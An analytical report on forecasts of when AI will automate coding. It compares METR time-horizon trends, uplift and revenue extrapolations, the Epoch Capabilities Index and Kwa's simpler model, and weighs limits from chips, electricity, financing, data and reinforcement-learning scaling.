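Another year of measurements may not show which curve is right. In November 2027, the first three curves would give horizons between 320 and 580 hours, so the highest would be less than twice the lowest. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was twelve times the bottom. A year later, the curves would be far enough apart to distinguish, but doing so would require tasks that take people years.

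### Why past data cannot rule out a ceiling

Growth might also level off. The usual model for this is the logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first, is steepest at its inflection point and then flattens towards a ceiling. Well before the inflection point, it is almost identical to an exponential. The exact relation is simple:

$$\frac{\text{logistic}}{\text{exponential}} = 1 - \frac{\text{present horizon}}{\text{ceiling}}$$

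The logistic curve is 1% below the exponential it started on when the horizon is at 1% of its ceiling, and 10% below when the horizon is at 10%. The gap reaches a factor of two only when the horizon is halfway to the ceiling, and individual measurements are uncertain by more than a factor of two.

If the horizon had a ceiling of 400 hours, or ten working weeks, it would never reach a work-year. Yet at 40 hours the doubling time would have lengthened only from 3.6 months to 4.0, a change no one could detect in the present data. METR notes that when a logistic curve is fitted to data from only the early part of the curve, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. It prefers the exponential because it has seen no sign of slowing. That is good evidence against a ceiling close to present horizons, but weak evidence against one ten times higher.

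*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's 15 leading models up to November 2025 and found that the inflection point passed on June 6, 2025. METR's paper had put it far in the future. Much of the difference probably comes from how each fit weighs errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so the last few models matter far more than all the others. Their curve fitted much better by that measure, though they warn that the comparison with METR's exponential is not a fair one.

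New data soon contradicted that particular curve. Its inflection point was in mid-2025, when leading models had horizons of about two hours. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling must have been roughly four hours. Eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a horizon of about 12 hours, by METR's corrected figures. Ge and colleagues had said they were only trying to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to produce a forecast themselves. They are still right that data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or a logistic curve.

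They also suggest why growth might look exponential and then stop. They treat a model's horizon as the product of its basic ability and its ability to reason step by step, with each following its own logistic curve. Developers began to train reasoning explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own in June 2026.

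More generally, they prove that if several such technologies multiply together and mature one after another, the product grows exponentially at first, then at a gradually falling rate, and flattens once the last technology has matured. So the trend could continue for as long as new technologies arrive in time to replace the old ones. Researchers have managed that so far, but nothing guarantees that they will for another five years. No theory underlies the trend. METR estimates each horizon without using the model's release date, and Nguyen and Fithian call the exponential growth "entirely empirical".

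### Should the curve bend upwards?

The AI Futures Project argues that the trend must at some point become superexponential, meaning steeper than an exponential curve. If an AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, has a toy model that shows how this could happen. Draw a person's performance on a project as a straight line that rises with the time spent on it, and do the same for an AI. The AI starts higher, because it knows more, but rises more slowly. The lines cross at

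$$t = \frac{\text{AI's head start}}{\text{person's rate} - \text{AI's rate}}$$

The AI does better up to that point, so *t* is its horizon. Suppose the AI's head start is ten points and the person gains ten points an hour. If the AI gains five points an hour, its horizon is two hours. At nine points an hour, the horizon is ten hours, and at 9.9 it is 100 hours. At ten, the person never catches up, so the horizon is infinite. Steady improvement in the AI's rate therefore makes its horizon grow faster and faster, without a sudden breakthrough.

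The physicist on the project's blog objected to almost every step. Exponential growth is much more common in nature than superexponential growth, which soon ends when it does occur, as in the chain reaction of a nuclear bomb. An AI is a finite system, so it cannot have an infinite horizon. Chess programs have long been better than human players and are still improving, but they don't solve infinitely long puzzles. With more computation, an AI's success rate on a problem climbs ever more slowly and then hits a limit, rather than rising in a straight line. Kokotajlo agreed with the last point but replied that the toy model behaves in much the same way with curved lines.

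Another reader pointed out that people can do things a field mouse could not do in unlimited time. If an AI were as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, no amount of human time would match it, and its horizon could reasonably be called "infinite". It would be infinite because horizons are measured in human time, not because the AI's abilities were unlimited. This is a good reason to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but it does not show that the steepening has started or that it will start by 2031.

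The measurements don't settle whether growth is faster than exponential. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is about 110 days. Taken at face value, the fall from 135 to 110 days in a year means each doubling took six or seven percent less time than the last, not far from the 10% in the table. But METR (2026) changed its tasks in January, which by itself shortened the measured doubling time. The data also fit a single change of pace in 2023 or 2024, followed by steady exponential growth. In METR's test on models up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which is a kind of superexponential. That test came before most of the recent acceleration.

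### Nobody knows the target

All these dates are for reaching a given horizon. To turn one into a date for automated coding, a forecaster has to decide which horizon, at which reliability, would be enough. No Automated Coder has ever existed, so forecasters can't calibrate this choice against a real case, and published guesses at 80% reliability range from a month to 125 years. The table below assumes that the 80% horizon is now seven hours and counts a year as 2,000 hours.

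| Required 80% horizon | Who suggested it | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | the physicist, for a superhuman coder | spring 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 1 year | Kokotajlo, since early 2026 | spring 2029 | August 2031 |
| 3 years | Kokotajlo, before that | autumn 2029 | mid-2032 |
| 125 years | Lifland, when the AI Futures Model came out | mid-2031 | autumn 2035 |

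A requirement of 125 years is longer than anyone works, but it makes more sense as an allowance for the difference between tidy benchmark tasks and the work of a real company. If the benchmark overstates AI's ability enough, only an enormous score on it would be enough. The physicist argued for a month because an AI that finishes a month's work in 20 minutes, four times out of five, is already superhuman in any sense that matters.

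Another argument for a low requirement is that AIs could split up long tasks. If one AI could divide a year's project into week-long pieces and hand them to others, a horizon of a week might be enough. A reader on the project's blog attributes this idea to Cotra, along with the caveat that dividing up a large project is itself a large task and much of what a good manager knows is hard to write down. Someone else pointed out that METR mostly tests models with generic software around them, and that an AI able to build better tools for itself could do more than its measured horizon suggests. The project replied that METR has since tried other set-ups, but that lowering the requirement a little would be reasonable.

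Kokotajlo's change to the required task length shows how much the forecast depends on judgement. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut it from three years to one because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At a doubling time of four months, Kokotajlo's estimate at the time, this brings the forecast forward by about six months. In the same update, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The rest of the shift came mainly from new measurements and shorter estimated doubling times. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, mainly because of estimates of how much AI was already speeding up research.

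Forecasters also have to choose the target and the shape of the curve together. If doublings start at 3.6 months and each takes 10% less time than the last, the 50% horizon reaches 125 years in early 2029. With a constant doubling time, it reaches only about 3.3 years by then. Two forecasters could therefore disagree about both the target and the curve and still predict the same month. Kokotajlo accepts this, and told the physicist that it was reasonable to assume a plain exponential with a lower target. The AI Futures Model lets users enter those assumptions.

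Other combinations are much further apart. The model has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Thomas Kwa notes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that changing this parameter could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to pin the parameter down, and built a simpler model that doesn't use time horizons.

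## What other trends are used to date the automation of coding?

Task length is hard to turn into a date because nobody knows how long a task an AI would need to handle before a company could do without its coders. Forecasters have therefore looked for trends whose endpoint is easier to guess. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project was considering two such trends, how much AI speeds up programmers and how much AI companies earn. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) turned both into forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, giving the most weight to the speed-up.

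### Extrapolating the speed-up

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a person or team. At 1x, AI makes no difference, so AI's own contribution is the uplift minus one. The method assumes that this contribution doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

$$\text{time to Automated Coder} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{required uplift} - 1}{\text{present uplift} - 1}\right)$$

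Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x. AI's contribution then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from mid-August 2026, which gives May 2028. Other inputs give quite different dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Required uplift | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | mid-2027 |
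| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | 7 months | 20x | mid-2030 |

The forecast date depends less on the required uplift than on the other inputs. The full AI Futures Model gives a requirement of 32x, which the forecasters lowered to 20x because the model ignores some of the inefficient ways AIs can get coding done. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, any requirement between 5x and 100x gives a date between June 2027 and May 2029. That range spans less than five doublings, while published guesses for the required time horizon run from a month to 125 years, which is more than ten doublings. This difference is the main reason the forecasters prefer uplift.

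Nobody knows the present uplift very well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the bottom of the range from a METR study of programmers, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff reported 4x in an April survey. Because the formula subtracts one from the uplift, small disagreements near 1x matter a great deal. An uplift of 1.2x means AI is contributing five times as much as it would at 1.04x.

The doubling time comes from the same kind of survey. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later, so AI's contribution (the uplift minus one) grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was well ahead of the long-run trend in capability. They replaced its release date with the date when the trend would have reached its level. Kokotajlo then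 chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

If employees exaggerate AI's contribution by the same factor in every survey, the doubling time is still right. But the two surveys used different methods, which may account for some of the growth between them. The AI Futures Project notes that the 1.25x figure was the median among staff selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, whereas the 4x figure was a geometric mean.

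A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog raised a more basic objection. Uplift measures how much AI helps human coders, so it doesn't apply to a company that has dismissed its coders. One of the forecasters replied that AIs will gradually take over all of the work, so uplift is a reasonable guide to how much remains. The reader was only partly persuaded, because a programmer who plans a component and has an AI build it is doing something different from a manager who asks for a result and leaves the planning to the AI. The reader suggested that it might be better to look at small companies that have shipped software and check how much coding experience their employees had.

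The objection matters because the uplift so far doesn't show how hard the remaining tasks will be to automate. If AI does half of a coder's tasks instantly and the coder does the rest at the usual speed, the uplift is 2x. To reach 20x in this way, AI must do 95% of the tasks, and the last 5% could be the easiest to automate or the hardest. Halstead has a related worry, that "epistemics and alignment" (roughly, whether people can rely on an AI's judgement and trust it to do what they want) could become the bottleneck. Uplift would then grow more slowly even if the AIs' technical skill kept improving.

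### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The forecasters corrected the doubling time using the trend in a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, since early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes a way to link benchmarks. If some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, and researchers can then compare models that have no benchmark in common.

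The formula comes from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* determines how sharply the score rises around that difficulty. A model scores 50% when *C* equals *D*. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but scores rise much more sharply on ARC-AGI. An increase in ECI from 140 to 150 should raise a model's score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has an ECI of 150.

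Although the calculation uses no dates, the best scores rise in nearly a straight line over time. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason step by step. Models without that training had gained six points a year. Extending the trend gave a score of about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. That is about five months ahead of the trend, though they caution that it is only one data point.

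A point on Epoch AI's index has no meaning by itself. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but Epoch AI warns that other quantities need not rise in step with the index. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months, the same as METR's January figure for the period since 2023.

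Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that the points are equal even in theory. The formula assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness, and this assumption alone determines how many points separate a score of 30% from one of 50%. Other curves can fit the scores just as well, so Lewis concludes that the index can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. The choice of curve has little effect on the general shape of the trend, but it matters more for claims about the size of a particular jump, such as Fable 5.2's.

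The choice of benchmarks matters too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress by fitting each curve to early data and testing it on later data. Three measures had sped up, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, but several accelerating curves predicted about equally well, so the report couldn't settle on a growth rate. All three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, which is not the kind of work developers have been training for. (It also had only a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.)

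Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, probably from a larger set of internal tests. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview made about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version, while outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's version. He suspects that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, which would make it the better guide to the automation of coding. If Mythos Preview was on trend, the uplift forecast needs no correction to its release date, and the surveys imply a doubling time of two months. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the Automated Coder would then arrive in spring 2027.

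The ECI alone can't date the automation of coding, because no score corresponds to an Automated Coder. Extending Epoch AI's line to the end of 2031 gives a score of about 240, but nobody knows how to interpret it. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Forecasters mainly use the ECI as a measure of capability that they can relate to something else, such as uplift or revenue.

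### Extrapolating revenue

The revenue method relates the ECI to the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points:

$$\text{future revenue} = \text{present revenue} \times 10^{\,\text{ECI gain}/15}$$

Each forecaster then guesses how much the leading developer would be earning when it first built an Automated Coder. If the guess is a hundred times present revenue, the ECI would have to rise by 30 points, which would take two years at the 15 points a year that the AI Futures Project assumes.

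That pace implies tenfold growth every year. Anthropic has grown that fast for several years, but Lifland and colleagues expect it to slow soon and put the current rate at five to seven times a year. At that rate, the same hundredfold increase would take 2.4 to 2.9 years. Slower growth also makes a mistake in the target matter more. If the true target is ten times the guess, the date is 14 to 17 months later instead of 12.

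Relating revenue to the ECI, instead of simply extending the revenue trend over time, lets the forecast respond to changes in the pace of AI development. In the model, capability and revenue both grow more slowly if companies build data centres more slowly, and faster if AI speeds up its own development.

Revenue can at least be read from company accounts, while uplift depends on people's impressions of their own work. But revenue can rise for reasons that have little to do with capability, such as a company devoting more of its chips to serving customers or charging them more. Readers on the project's blog pointed out that some of the money in 2026 came from corporate trials and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers. Revenue can also lag behind capability, because several companies with equally good models would compete on price.

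The revenue target is also harder to justify than the uplift target. In April, the AI Futures Project suggested watching for the point when revenue from AI coding was about to exceed the combined income of all software engineers. That is a sensible landmark, but it could come years before or after the arrival of an Automated Coder. AI coding could bring in that much revenue by helping engineers who keep their jobs, and a company could have an Automated Coder long before its customers adopted it.

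### How the AI Futures Model uses these trends

The AI Futures Model connects the trends to the causes of progress, starting from forecasts of computing power and the number of human researchers. Researchers use computing power to run experiments and find better algorithms, which increase effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The model combines the work of people and AI agents into total coding labour. More coding labour speeds up research, and the cycle repeats.

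The share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 105%. The ceiling is above 100% so that the curve reaches 100% at a finite level of capability. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always do a few coding tasks better than AI. As a result, uplift grows almost exponentially at first and then faster as full automation approaches.

Forecasters must specify three things about this curve: how much uplift AI provides now, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. In the task-length and revenue versions, they set the required capability by extending a trend to a target they guess. In the uplift version, they enter today's uplift and its doubling time, and the model calculates the required capability.

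The simple uplift formula can give a rough estimate of that capability. The August update put the ECI at 161, rising by 15 points a year. Kokotajlo's 21 months then correspond to about 27 points, so an Automated Coder would have an ECI of about 188. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is about halfway between those two scores. If progress continued from 174 at the same rate, the date would move from May 2028 to about October 2027. However, 161 was more than three points below Epoch AI's trend line in August, so some of the jump only caught up with the trend.

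In the model's second phase, which follows the Automated Coder, AI gradually takes over choosing research directions. In the third, AI systems improve their successors with little human help. Until August, new algorithms took effect immediately in the model. It now simulates the training of each leading AI, so a discovery helps only after developers have trained a system that uses it. This makes the later phases slower.

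### METR's eight-parameter model

The full model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to tell which of them are responsible for a date. The simpler model that Thomas Kwa built for METR in February 2026 has eight, and estimates when AI will do 99% of AI research and development. It consists of three equations:

$$R = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}$$

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = R\,S^{1-\beta}$$

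$$f = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v\,(\ln CS - \ln E)}}$$

The first equation calculates research output (*R*) from human labour (*L*), computing power (*C*) and the share of tasks that AI can do (*f*). People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets twice as much labour when *f* is 50% and 100 times as much when it is 99%. But the exponent *α* is small, because adding people to a project brings diminishing returns. If *α* is 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, 100 times the labour produces only 2.5 times the research. Growth in computing power, which Kwa expects to be 2.6-fold a year until 2029, would produce the same increase in less than a year and a half.

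The second equation describes how research improves software. *S* is the efficiency of the algorithms, and *β* measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. If *β* is 0.5, making the software four times as efficient halves the rate at which the same research effort improves it further.

In the third equation, *CS* is effective compute and *E* is the amount at which AI can do half of the tasks. The number *v* determines how quickly automation rises with capability. Kwa thinks that going from 50% to 73% of tasks takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

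These equations contain the uplift method. In Kwa's model the uplift is 1/(1 − *f*), and a little algebra gives

$$\text{uplift} - 1 = \left(\frac{CS}{E}\right)^{v}$$

So if effective compute grows exponentially, AI's contribution does too. Kwa assumes that software was improving fivefold a year in January 2026. Combined with the growth in computing power, this means effective compute was growing 13-fold a year and AI's contribution was doubling every five to 14 months, depending on *v*. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end of that range.

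This is a large part of why one method gives 2028 and the other 2032. Kwa's target is also higher, since 99% automation corresponds to an uplift of 100x. With an uplift of 1.6x in January 2026 and a doubling time of nine months, both near the middle of Kwa's ranges, a constant trend would reach 20x in late 2029 and 100x in mid-2031. The simulations give 2032, probably because Kwa expects the growth of staff and computing power to slow from 2029.

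Kwa made several other choices that delay automation. In the model, AI never does quite all of the work, more AI work on other tasks can't make up for a shortage of human labour, and research taste is not a separate skill that could speed up progress further. However, the way the model combines labour and computing power makes progress slightly faster than in the AI Futures Model.

The result is most sensitive to *β* and *v*, but even with a *β* of 0.9, near the top of the range, the median date is 2034. Kwa infers that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. That is a strong claim for a model built in about 15 hours, and Kwa puts little weight on the exact date. His definition of hitting a wall is also broad, and includes a slowdown in computing power and staff around 2030 with no new breakthroughs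 or ways to spend resources.

### Do the methods confirm one another?

The task-length, uplift and revenue versions of the AI Futures Model all gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder when run with Kokotajlo's inputs. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence, since he had guessed only the inputs and the model had calculated the dates from them.

These estimates are much weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be. In April, four months before the new methods appeared, Kokotajlo had published a median of mid-2028, based on task length. The simple uplift formula then gave May 2028. The forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before settling on his inputs. The revenue that would mark an Automated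 Coder is also so uncertain that a forecaster who expected 2028 could easily choose a figure that gave that date.

The three versions also share most of their components, including the forecasts of computing power. If data centres take longer to build than expected, all three dates will be too early.

The forecasters' own disagreement suggests that the choice of trend matters less than who chooses the inputs. These are their overall forecasts for the Automated Coder from August:

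| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasters used the same model and the same three methods, yet their medians are up to 26 months apart. Some of the gap comes from adjustments they made afterwards. Lifland added time for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for data shortages. Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

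METR's simpler model isn't independent either, because it is a reduced version of the AI Futures Model and its inputs are, in Kwa's words, "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". It does show that a forecast of rapid automation doesn't depend on the most speculative parts of the larger model, such as superexponential growth. But if forecasters share a mistaken view of how fast algorithms are improving, a simpler model will contain the same error.

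The ECI and METR's time horizon both accelerated in 2024, but this agreement may mean less than it seems to. Lewis points out that researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. A change in the kind of test they write could therefore change the slope of both trends.

Kwa can't test the model on earlier years, because AI did little of the research before 2025, so better evidence would have to come from measuring the model's inputs. He suggests repeating the uplift study as AI models improve, and giving older AI models the jobs that people now give to newer ones. Either would show how much automation a given gain in capability brings, which is where Kwa's and Kokotajlo's forecasts differ most.

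## Can computing power, data and investment keep growing until 2031?

The forecasts by the AI Futures Project and METR's Thomas Kwa all depend on how long computing power keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives most of the current growth rates, and its separate studies of data centres and company spending supply the last three rows of the table.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
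| Computation used to train a frontier language model | 5x |
| Cost of that training | 3.5x |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5x |
| Capacity of the largest single data centre | 3.3x |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4x |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3x |

The first three rows are consistent, because 3.5 times 1.49 is about 5.2. Most of the growth in training computation therefore comes from higher spending. If spending stayed flat, better chips alone would raise training computation by about half each year, and a tenfold increase would take nearly six years instead of 17 months.

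### Chips and construction

Training runs can grow much faster than the world's supply of chips partly because the leading developers have been taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A developer that starts with an eighth of the total and doubles its share every year will need all of it after three years. It could keep its training runs growing somewhat longer by moving chips from serving customers to training.

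The length of frontier training runs has also grown by 1.4x a year, but Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

Around 2028 or 2029, growth in training computation should slow towards that of chip supply, which is 2.5x a year. Measured in doublings, that is a little over half the present growth rate of training computation. Growth in chip supply may be slowing too. Epoch AI has found some evidence of a slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

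Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which uses figures from mid-2025, makes a case for an earlier slowdown. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion in one go, so they fund it in steps and wait to see what each step earns. The wait grows by about a year with every tenfold increase in scale. On this reasoning, the first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than in 2030 as the simple trend implies.

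That slowdown had not begun by late 2026. The article put the growth of OpenAI's computing stock at 2.2x a year, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* now puts the growth of the company's spending at 3x. The article also projected that Meta's Hyperion data centre would arrive in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have more than twice the capacity of today's largest site by January 2028. The longest delays are still to come, however. A chip factory not yet being planned would open around 2031, too late to help much by the end of the period.

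The more optimistic studies don't extend to 2031 either. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined power, chips, data and the unavoidable delays inside a training run, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. The largest run in Epoch AI's published findings, for xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If computation grew fivefold a year, a run 400 times larger would be reached by spring 2029. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also argues that existing trends in computing, investment, data and energy can continue until 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* expects training computation to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. These last two differ by only a year or two on when the trend ends, and neither gives much reason to expect fivefold growth throughout 2031.

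### Electricity and local opposition

AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. One gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, estimate in a white paper quoted by Longterm Wiki that the largest training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

The difficulty is getting that much power to one place. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need nine gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that Epoch AI considered power a more likely constraint than chips or capital. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Developers can avoid part of the problem by spreading a training run across several sites.

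Developers also need permission to build. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A developer refused by one town can look for another, but the new search adds months to a project that, at this size, already takes about two years. A state or national moratorium would be a much larger obstacle.

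### Money

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If the annual rate kept growing fourfold each year, it would pass $1 trillion around the end of 2028 and $60 trillion by the end of 2031, about half of what the world economy now produces. One company's spending will not grow that much, so the question is whether the growth will slow gradually or stop suddenly.

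Revenue growth is the best argument for a gradual slowdown. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that the leading developer's revenue was growing fivefold to sevenfold a year, faster than either company's spending on computing. As long as that continues, a developer can pay for a growing share of its chips from revenue.

The companies that build most of the data centres increasingly rely on borrowing. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The Bank of England estimates that the bonds the largest cloud companies issue for AI will more than double this year, to over $305 billion. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), that is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

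The Bank warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. It also described repeated swings in investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings. Government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several rich countries, which makes borrowing more expensive for everyone.

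The Bank's warning is about financial stability. It describes how AI investment could fall quickly, but doesn't forecast that it will. If lenders lost confidence in 2028, data centres already under construction would probably still open, so the effect on training would appear a year or two later.

### Data and its substitutes

Developers first train models on text written by people, and the supply is finite. Epoch AI estimates that it will run out between 2026 and 2032, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. *Slowdown After 2028* puts this close to the end of the decade's growth in computing, so growth in training text and computing could slow at about the same time.

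Practice problems for reinforcement learning are the main substitute. A model can learn from many attempts at one good problem. Scale AI, which supplies training data, reported in February 2026 that almost half its new training projects included such problems, according to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026). Through these problems, developers can buy knowledge that professionals might never have written down. Better models also help people prepare the problems faster. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can therefore speed up even if each improvement takes more total work than the last.

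A shortage of text may hardly affect coding, because a program can check most code, but it may hold back work that needs judgement. *Slowdown After 2028* raises a more serious doubt, that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities the model had already learned from text. In that case, practice problems could not replace the missing text for long.

### Better algorithms

Progress in algorithms is harder to measure than progress in chips. According to the same Longterm Wiki summary, algorithmic efficiency doubles every six to 12 months, which is two- to fourfold growth a year. Combined with fivefold growth in training computation, this means effective compute grows 10x to 20x a year. Kwa estimated 13x, based on slower growth in computing and faster growth in software.

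If computing power grows more slowly, algorithms may also improve more slowly, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in computing. Since time horizons and computing both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that the two must speed up or slow down together. On this model, a slowdown in computing would slow AI progress both directly and by slowing improvements in algorithms.

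Their model assumes that AI cannot keep improving itself through software alone (the next section looks at how much AI already contributes). The steady rates it relies on are also in doubt. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, notes that horizons grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, although computing did not speed up to match. It attributes this to developers having found a way to improve models using only a small fraction of their training computation.

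### Was the speed-up since 2024 a one-off?

That way was reinforcement learning, which developers may have been able to scale up cheaply only once. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) explains that they began with so little of it that they could increase it tenfold several times with little effect on the total cost of training. The table shows how this changes, with the computation for a model's initial training on text set at 1.

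| Reinforcement learning | Total training | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2x |

Each row brings roughly the same gain in performance, but the first tenfold increase adds 9% to the total, while the last multiplies it by nine.

Reinforcement learning also brings only modest gains for the computation it uses. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared OpenAI's published charts for its first reasoning models on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much computation to answer the questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore raises the score about as much as a threefold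 increase in the computation used to answer.

xAI published a chart in July 2025 that suggested Grok 4 had already reached the third row. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and expected one or two more jumps before cheap growth ended. After that, developers would have to let models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them.

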